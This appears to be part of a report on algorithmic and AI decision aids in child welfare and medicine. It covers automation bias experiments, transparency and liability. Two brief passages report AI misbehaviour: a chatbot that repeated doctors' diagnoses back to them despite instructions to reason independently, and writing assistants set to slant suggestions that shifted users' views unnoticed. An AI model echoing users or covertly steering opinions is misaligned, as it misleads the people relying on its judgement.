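The correction reversed another finding. Judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0% of children in the original data, and staff using the tool did so for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool scored 48.4% and staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate, and compared judging staff by these outcomes to rating players "at a game they are not actually playing".

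Later studies are more favourable to the tool. Stanford researchers working for the county compared the period before the tool with October 2019 to March 2021. They estimated that the racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32%, but this result was not statistically significant. A study by Rittenhouse and colleagues put the reduction at 46%. According to Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, that study also found that the gap in removals among investigated families fell from 4.3% to 1.2%. Unlike the figures in the table, the Stanford analysis adjusted for the children's risk scores, and it covered a later version of the tool.

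The Stanford estimates also include the effects of the pandemic and other changes in county policy. For example, the share of investigations that led to a case for services fell by 20% after the county began using the tool, but it also fell by 18% for the serious allegations that the county must always investigate. The tool had no role in those investigations, so something else probably caused most of the decline.

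A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty. A trial of a similar call-screening tool in a Colorado county found that giving staff the score halved the racial gap in investigations. According to *Better Together?* (2025), the improvement was among children with low scores. Staff may have become less inclined to investigate a Black child when they could compare their first impression with a low score. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues. A score that would widen the gap if staff always followed it can still narrow the gap when they treat it as one piece of evidence.

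### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Illinois used a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback, which the non-profit Eckerd Connects had developed in Florida and ran with a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. It searched the state's electronic files and gave each allegedly abused child a score from 1 to 100. The Illinois child welfare agency had supplied the data and could see the scores, but Eckerd and Mindshare refused to reveal details of the formula, even after the deaths of children whom the tool had not flagged as high risk.

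The agency's screens presented the score as the chance that a child would die or suffer serious injury within two years. The *Chicago Tribune* found more than 4,100 children with scores of 90% or higher, and 369 with scores of 100%, in data quoted in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017). The scores alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about these percentages. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, about 3,700 would be killed or seriously injured within two years. The official count of children who died from abuse or neglect in the United States in 2015 was 1,670. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the forecast also covers serious injuries, which are more common than deaths. Still, a caseworker had good reason to distrust a forecast that 369 children were certain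 to be killed or seriously injured.

Eckerd Connects explained in its reply to the *Tribune* that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe harm. A score of 100 meant a very close match. The screen had described the scores differently, and Eckerd called that wording confusing and said it had corrected it as soon as it learned of the problem. An accurate label would have been enough for caseworkers to avoid this misunderstanding, even without the formula.

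Eckerd also said that it recommends giving the scores to experienced reviewers trained on its model, who can re-examine a case with the front-line worker. In Illinois, however, the alerts went directly to caseworkers. The 4,100 children were fewer than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases analysed over two years. That small share is a reasonable answer to the charge that the tool flagged everyone, but it doesn't help a caseworker decide what to do about a child marked 100%.

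The tool also missed children who died. One was 17-month-old Semaj Crosby, found dead in her home in April 2017 after at least ten investigations by the agency. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the *Tribune* found many data entry errors in two cases the tool missed. The program also failed to link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or other adults in the home. Eckerd blamed the state's data and said accurate data would have produced different results. Without the formula, Illinois could not easily test that claim.

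The agency's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". A few missed deaths are weak evidence of poor prediction, since any tool will miss some events this rare. A proper test would compare how often flagged and unflagged children later came to harm. Hurley also attributes the decision partly to the vendors' secrecy, and The Chronicle of Social Change adds that Walker's predecessor had awarded the contract without competitive bidding.

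### What ownership can and cannot explain

The two cases differ in too many ways besides ownership to support the conclusion that public ownership succeeded where private control failed.

| | Allegheny County | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Foster care and, at first, a new report | Death or serious injury |
| Who used the scores | Hotline screeners and supervisors | Caseworkers |
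| How the agency chose the tool | Open competition | Contract without bidding |
| Known data problems | Queries that wrongly returned zeros | Entry errors and unlinked family records |
| What the agency could examine | The model and its inputs | The scores and its own data |

Illinois was trying to predict deaths and grave injuries, which is much harder than predicting foster care placement, as Allegheny did. Allegheny had 18 calls that preceded a death or grave injury in a period with almost 77,000 allegations, or about one in every 4,300. Foster care placement is far more common, so predictions of it are easier to make and test, though it measures harm less directly. Allegheny also had a combined database, its own analysts, foundation money and a director who had been in charge since 1996. Several other states were still using Rapid Safety Feedback when Illinois stopped.

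Neither case separates the effects of ownership from those of openness. A county could keep its own model secret, and a company could sign a contract that lets the agency inspect everything. Walker, who still thought predictive tools were useful, praised Allegheny for its transparency. Los Angeles County made a similar distinction when it dropped a private tool after a brief trial, then began work on a new one with the team that had built Allegheny's.

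Openness made errors easier to find and correct. Both agencies gave their tools faulty data. Allegheny disclosed the fault and let researchers measure its effects. When the county later corrected the researchers' data, they changed their conclusion about accuracy. In Illinois, the public learned about the scores because a newspaper used the state's public records law.

Allegheny's ownership of the tool gave control mostly to its managers, who could change the inputs, the threshold for the "mandatory" label and the rules for overriding it. A screener who thought the tool predicted the wrong thing had no more power to change it than a nurse has to change Epic's sepsis model, and would be objecting to an employer, as EviCore's doctors would. Ownership can make a public agency answerable for the settings, but it does not by itself give front-line staff a say in them.

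Maintaining their own model also takes skills that many agencies lack. Dalton told Hurley that leaders of public welfare agencies can easily be "sold a bill of goods" because they have little expertise in evaluating vendors' products. An agency that can't evaluate a vendor's model would probably struggle to maintain its own.

### Criticism of the Allegheny tool

The county's data cover poor families much more thoroughly than rich ones. For example, the tool can use records of a parent's addiction treatment at a public clinic but not with a private therapist. ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), a national survey of such tools, warns that child welfare agencies already scrutinize Indigenous, Black and poor families disproportionately. In 2022, an Associated Press review questioned the reliability of tools like Allegheny's and raised concerns that they could harden racial disparities.

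Dalton accepted much of this, telling Hurley that all the data behind the algorithm were biased because they reflect "who gets reported". The county responds that screeners are also biased, and that their biases are less consistent. Walter Smith, a county official, pointed out that a screener who grew up with an alcoholic parent may react more strongly to a parent's drinking. An ethics review that the county commissioned before the launch concluded that using the tool was ethical. It also concluded that refusing to use the most accurate tool available might be unethical, though the strength of that argument depends on what the tool predicts accurately.

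In the second version, introduced in late 2018, the county stopped using public assistance as an input and added birth records. This answered one objection about poverty, but the tool could still use other public records that poor families are more likely to have.

The first version of the tool used records of public mental health and addiction treatment, so a parent's diagnosis could contribute to a child's score. Critics object that this can count a disability, or the decision to seek help for it, against a parent. The county's general reply to such concerns is that staff weigh the score alongside their own expertise and can offer services instead of opening an investigation. This discretion protects a disabled parent only if the screener realises that a diagnosis has raised the score, but screeners see the score without the reasons for it.

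The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the county cautious praise in 2018 because the county used the tool only to decide which calls to investigate, not whether to remove children. The tool has since outlasted several private competitors. In October 2026 the county still described the tool on its website as part of call screening and said it was helping other agencies decide whether to adopt a similar one.

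## Experiments on professionals given wrong advice

Allegheny County's screeners received wrong scores by accident. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some professionals to receive deliberately wrong advice and others to receive sound advice or none, so they can attribute a large difference in decisions to the advice. Most of these experiments use written cases instead of real patients, so they are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how many patients it harms.

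### Doctors with a misleading chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

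Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages include three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss was probably larger among those who read a wrong recommendation. Because every doctor in the trial could use ChatGPT, the results can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done without it.

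Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI tool without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. More than half of the matching errors among doctors who saw the suggestion would therefore have happened anyway, and with so few doctors, the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

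### Help and harm in the same trial

The assistant in the Spanish study also helped. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which they included the right one rose from 62.3% without the assistant to 74.6% with it. The comparison favoured the assistant because doctors without it could not look anything up. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with its vendor. But other trials have found gains too.

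In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

That good result depended heavily on the tool being right. Doctors switched to the AI's answer in 64% of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and the AI was right, and in 35% of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. If a worse tool had reversed those two totals and the doctors had switched at the same rates, they would have gained about 31 right answers and lost about 61. So doctors who review every answer in the same way can end up more or less accurate than they were at first, depending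 on a model they did not choose.

Professionals also reject good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US generalist doctors to write treatment plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. The doctors wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they often left out the model's sound suggestions, and still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the model's. Those who used the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average.

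In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, participants overrode AI advice in 30.5% of trials. The advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases, so overriding it introduced more errors than it fixed, as it did for most of the bail judges. When a tool is usually right, people have many more chances to reject good advice than bad, so this result doesn't by itself mean that they are bad at telling the two apart.

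*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in which Dutch participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in all three experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them more alert. Professionals may therefore be wary of machine advice in some settings. The study does not contradict the medical trials, since a doctor can trust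 a chatbot too much without trusting it more than a colleague.

The effect may also be weaker in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers looked for traces of the chatbot's assessments in the doctors' notes and found no detectable difference between doctors who had received the assessments and those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it provides little evidence about wrong advice, because a doctor who adopted a few bad suggestions would barely change the average note.

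### Does experience protect?

Before language models, the standard evidence came from two studies published in 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

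| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, which would be a high error rate for a product in clinical use. Readers who see errors less often, such as once a week, might be better or worse at noticing them.

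In the other study, published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. A sound model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and a model with a built-in bias lowered it by 11. One biased version favoured a diagnosis of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Unlike the mammography study, this one also measured accuracy without AI, so it shows that biased advice was worse than none.

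Later work confirms that wrong advice lowers accuracy, even among doctors who had AI training and were free to ignore the tool. The evidence that experience protects against wrong advice is less consistent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that years of experience made no significant difference among 70 US doctors using a customised chatbot, but its advice was mostly good, so the doctors had few errors to resist. Professional knowledge can help, but it does not remove the problem. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI made a wrong suggestion about a tutoring decision without giving reasons, tutors made the wrong choice 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. When the AI also gave written reasons, the tutors had no significant advantage.

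### When following the advice hides the evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested whether doctors learn from results. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

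| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug | 50 | 0 |
| Doctors' rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

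The doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and believed it worked better in them. When the drug did nothing, they still rated it moderately effective in both groups. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how they used the drug. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public.

Following the label made it harder to discover that the label was wrong. To judge a drug, a doctor must compare treated patients with untreated ones. With the drug that worked, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. A hospital that gives extra care to everyone with a high risk score has the same difficulty checking whether the score picks the right people.

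The task was artificial, and the doctors knew nothing about the disease except what the experiment told them. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be sensible in that position. Clinicians usually have good reason to trust an established protocol over their own last few patients. But by the sixtieth patient, the doctors' ratings should have reflected the recoveries they had seen, and they mostly did not.

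### Advice with a hidden goal

The wrong advice in these experiments benefited nobody, whereas Purdue's alert benefited a buyer the doctors didn't know about. The best-known experiments on assistants with a hidden aim have tested members of the public rather than professionals.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested the same idea in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were slanted or that their own views had shifted. Telling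 them about the slant, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

A doctor choosing a drug has training and guidelines to rely on, so may be harder to sway than someone with a weakly held opinion about social media. But even an effect as small as that of Practice Fusion's alert can matter, and an experiment with 50 doctors would almost certainly miss it.

### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians the reasons for a tool's answer helps them notice when those reasons are bad. They highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that supposedly drove their slanted model's answer, some of which had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Clinicians' accuracy was 9 points below the unaided level with the highlighting and 11 points below without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, also says the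 explanations failed to eliminate the effect.

Language models can provide written explanations, which give a doctor more to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. They were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. There was no significant gain for those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications.

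When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it most often if it gave a ranked list. They adopted the list's wrong top answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for a single wrong answer and 30% for wrong step-by-step reasoning. A vendor could easily choose the list as the safer display, because listing alternatives seems cautious and resembles how doctors are taught to think.

The case for step-by-step reasoning is weaker than it looks because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the top of the list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, though a separate analysis that adjusted statistically for correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.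 The study had only 20 cases, with four to seven wrong in each format, which is too few to separate the effect of better explanations from that of better answers.

Citations can similarly help or mislead. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. When the AI was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched in 77% of cases if they saw support and 34% if they did not. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 35% of cases if they saw support and 92% if they did not. The last two figures come from 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its sources look better. Checking the sources, as a careful reader should, protected the doctors when the sources were plainly irrelevant but worked against them when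 a source appeared to fit.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compared simpler and more detailed presentations of AI advice. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect.

### Warnings and training

The doctors misled by ChatGPT in Pakistan had just spent 20 hours learning about AI, including its weaknesses. The course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. Skitka reports a simulated flight task in which students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the automated aid was not. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six prompts that the gauges contradicted, and only one student resisted all six. In a further experiment, Skitka's group found that training people specifically about automation bias reduced errors of this kind. Neither the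 training nor a second crew member helped people notice problems the aid had missed.

A warning about the particular case seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy score. The score was the average of ratings by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The true effect could plausibly range from about 1 to 14 points, and the trial did not test the traffic light separately from the benchmark information.

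The traffic light helps only when the other models detect the mistake. They may detect errors that researchers insert by hand more easily than errors that several models share because they were trained on similar text. Somebody also has to decide how low the score must fall before the light turns red, which is another threshold that the doctor does not control.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

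People tend to start from the first answer they see and adjust it, so another remedy is to hide the tool's output until the professional has recorded a judgement. Many public systems show the output first. In Catalonia, a tool called RisCanvi rates inmates' risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rated high risk went on to reoffend. Officials do not see the 18% figure when they use the tool.

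Agudo and colleagues compared showing people AI advice before and after they made their own judgement. The participants were members of the public, who read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when they saw it before judging for themselves.

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after making their own decision. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher than those who decided first. The advice was not deliberately wrong, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so anchoring on it was often reasonable. Deciding first protects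 against the tool's errors, so it is most useful when the tool is wrong often or in ways that matter, but it can reduce accuracy when the tool is usually better than its user.

In the same trial, doctors who decided first pasted their answers into the chatbot with the case. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often failed to do so. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would be relying on their own judgement repeated back to them, as with Epic's first sepsis score. Doctors can avoid this by recording their first judgement where the model has no access to it.

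One variation shows people the advice only when it contradicts their own judgement. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people comparing photographs followed AI advice less when it was shown this way. When wrong advice contradicted a correct judgement, they kept their own answer 84% of the time. They also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

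### Being answerable for the result

Lawmakers and employers often assume that people will check a machine's output if they have to answer for it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task like the one above. They varied what the students had to justify afterwards. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions followed fewer wrong prompts and missed fewer problems. Making students answer for other parts of the task did not have this benefit.

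Later results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, an experiment on choosing job applicants found that stressing the user's responsibility for the final decision did not help, but showing separate ratings instead of a single overall score did.

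Accountability also made no significant difference in the test with working professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a flight simulator and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards. Feeling responsible may not have caused the extra checking, because conscientious pilots may tend to do both.

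Accountability plausibly helps when it is new to people and concerns accuracy. Students in a laboratory are not normally held accountable for their decisions. Pilots and doctors already expect to answer for mistakes, so an extra reminder adds little. An insurer's reviewer with an hourly quota is accountable to a manager for speed and to patients and regulators for accuracy, but only speed is measured every day. None of these experiments tested what happens when the vendor is also held accountable.

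### Skill after regular use

A professional who relies on a tool for long enough may lose the ability to work without it and the knowledge needed to override it. The most discussed evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

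The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. It fits the idea that doctors had come to wait for the highlighting instead of searching for themselves.

However, the study observed a change over time and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The centres also became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, about half of them with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths for reasons unrelated to skill. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same centres' rate without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill alone would not easily explain this, because the AI was meant to compensate for it. The patients or working conditions may also have changed.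 Three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts. A stronger study would assign some doctors to regular AI use and others to none, then test all of them without it.

### The experiment nobody has run

Few of these studies vary who configured the tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc came closest by varying whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Most other researchers chose the settings themselves and used the same ones for everyone in a group. The experiments therefore show that professionals often follow wrong advice, but they don't show whether professionals would follow it less often if they had chosen the threshold themselves, or had known who chose it and why.

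The way a chatbot is configured may affect how much it helps doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in which those with access to an ordinary language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but gave their chatbot standing instructions to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and criticise both. Their doctors gained 7 to 10 points. The instructions may explain the larger gain, but so may the doctors' familiarity with AI, since 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used it before, compared with 8% in the later one.

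A direct test could use an alert with an adjustable threshold, like the invented sepsis tool. Researchers would randomly divide nurses or doctors into three groups:

- **Own choice:** each person sees how many missed patients and false alarms each threshold produces, then picks one.
- **Vendor's choice, unexplained:** each person gets the threshold that a partner in the first group picked, but learns only that the vendor set it.
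- **Vendor's choice, explained:** each person gets a partner's threshold in the same way, and also sees the figures that the partner saw.

Because partners share a threshold, they would see the same alerts for the same patients. A difference between the first and third groups would come from having made the choice, and a difference between the second and third from knowing what it involved. The researchers would include some ill patients who don't trigger an alert, because most of the trials described here tested bad advice rather than missing alerts. They would record whether participants caught those patients and whether they dismissed false alarms. In another version, the researchers could secretly set the tool to favour the vendor, for instance by raising the threshold to save money, and ask participants afterwards whether they had noticed.

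The study would have to be bigger than most of its predecessors, such as the one by Qazi and colleagues, which had 44 participants. Suppose that people miss 40% of the ill patients for whom there is no alert, and that choosing the threshold themselves would reduce this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 350 decisions about such patients in each group if every decision were independent. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, which might double the number needed to 700. If each participant saw six of these patients, each group would need about 120 people, or 360 across three groups.

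The experiment would also have to include time pressure. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, while EviCore's reported quota allowed four. If choosing the threshold made people more careful only when they had twelve minutes, it would do little to help a reviewer working to that quota.

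## Who is liable when the advice was wrong

When wrong advice injures a patient, a court may have to decide who pays. In the United States, the decision depends mostly on state law, which applies different tests to the doctor, the hospital and the vendor.

In the invented sepsis example, the hospital's tool raises an alert at a score of 70. A patient scores 62, and the screen shows "low risk". The doctor notices a slight fever and falling blood pressure, reads the score and decides to wait until morning. The patient has sepsis, gets antibiotics nine hours late and loses a leg. The threshold was the vendor's default, and the hospital never changed it. At a threshold of 50, the tool would have raised an alert.

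### The doctor

A patient suing for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. The breach is usually the hardest to prove. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), courts increasingly ask what a competent doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available, and rely less on what doctors customarily do. In the US, a jury normally decides whether the doctor met the standard, after hearing experts hired by each side.

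The doctor's best defence is that the signs were mild and the score supported waiting. The patient's expert would reply that falling blood pressure called for action regardless of the score. The score is evidence that the decision was reasonable, but it doesn't excuse a doctor who ignored the chart.

The patient must also show that earlier treatment would probably have saved the leg. If it would have saved the leg in only 40 of 100 such patients, the claim fails under the traditional rule, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance. The same problem arises in a claim against the hospital or the vendor.

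Vendors' terms of use don't help the doctor. Erin Silvertooth, a psychiatrist who spent two years on expert panels for the Texas Medical Board, quotes a typical clause in the opinion article *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026): "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." The panels judged whether doctors had met the standard of care, and nobody on them asked about the software's terms. Silvertooth argues that such a clause can even hurt doctors, because they have agreed in writing that the judgement was theirs alone. A medical board decides on discipline, not compensation, but a patient's lawyer could use the clause in the same way.

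Some professionals are protected from liability. US judges, for example, are immune from damages claims over their judicial decisions, so a defendant whose sentence was based on a faulty risk score can appeal but can't sue the judge for compensation.

### The hospital

An employer generally has to pay for its employees' negligence, so if the doctor is a hospital employee and was careless, the hospital is liable to the patient too. Many US doctors are independent contractors, and hospitals often use this as a defence, but it can fail if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital.

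The patient's other option is to sue the hospital over its own conduct. Many states require hospitals to take reasonable care over their equipment and procedures. The patient could argue that a careful hospital would have tested the tool on its own cases and found that it missed half of the ill patients. The hospital would reply that it used the vendor's recommended setting, as other hospitals did. That defence weakens as testing becomes normal, and most hospitals that use predictive AI already say they test all or most of their models for accuracy.

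Testing carries its own legal risk. A hospital that measured the missed cases and kept the threshold at 70 has a record showing it knew about them. It would need to show why it accepted them, for instance because its nurses couldn't handle 91 more alerts for every 1,000 patients. A committee that wrote down its reasons is in a much better position than one that left the default in place.

### The vendor

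A patient can sue a vendor for negligence or under product liability law, which covers defective designs and inadequate warnings. Many states judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is often difficult to show with AI. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School said patients may struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, propose a better design or prove that the AI caused the harm.

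The threshold is easier to challenge than the weights, because the challenger only has to propose a different number. Lowering it from 70 to 50 would have added about five false alarms for each extra patient found, so a jury that called the higher threshold unreasonable would in effect be deciding that a missed case of sepsis is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Most jurors could judge that without seeing the source code.

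The vendor still has several defences:

- **Software may not be a product.** Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which product liability law may not apply. This is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, so far as they concerned the design of its app.
- **The doctor was the one to warn.** In many states the maker of a medical product meets its duty by warning the doctor, who is expected to use that information in treating the patient.
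- **Federal approval can block state claims.** The Supreme Court held in 2008 that it does so for many claims about devices that have passed the strictest federal review. Most AI devices go through a lighter process, which usually doesn't give the same protection.
- **The tool was only advisory.** The vendor says that it supplied information and the doctor made the decision.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the advisory defence worked. The developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Accepting the same argument in the sepsis case would mean giving more weight to the doctor's power to ignore "low risk" than to the vendor's choice of when to display it.

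### Clauses that move the loss

The patient never signed the contract between hospital and vendor, so its terms can't normally stop the patient from suing either of them. But they can determine who ends up paying. The most important term is the indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide for buyers, reports that vendors typically try to exclude the tool's outputs from the indemnities they give. An indemnity may cover only intellectual property claims, such as that the software copied someone else's work. Many contracts also cap the vendor's total liability, sometimes with a higher cap for patient harm.

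Suppose a jury awards the patient $2 million and puts 20% of the fault on the doctor, 30% on the hospital and 50% on the vendor. In some states the patient can collect the vendor's share from the hospital, which then has to recover it from the vendor.

| Contract between hospital and vendor | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause on the subject | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
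| Vendor's liability to the hospital capped at $300,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor for claims about outputs | $400,000 | $1,600,000 | $0 |

The jury assigns fault the same way in every row. In the bottom row, the vendor loses nothing by shipping a poor threshold, except perhaps its reputation and future sales.

According to ArentFox Schiff, vendors are especially keen to exclude outputs from the indemnity when the hospital has modified, customised or fine-tuned the model. Yet Epic advises hospitals to customise its prediction tools. Under a badly drafted clause, a hospital that followed this advice could lose protection that a hospital using the factory settings would keep. A buyer should therefore make sure that changing a threshold or retraining the model as the vendor recommends doesn't cancel the indemnity.

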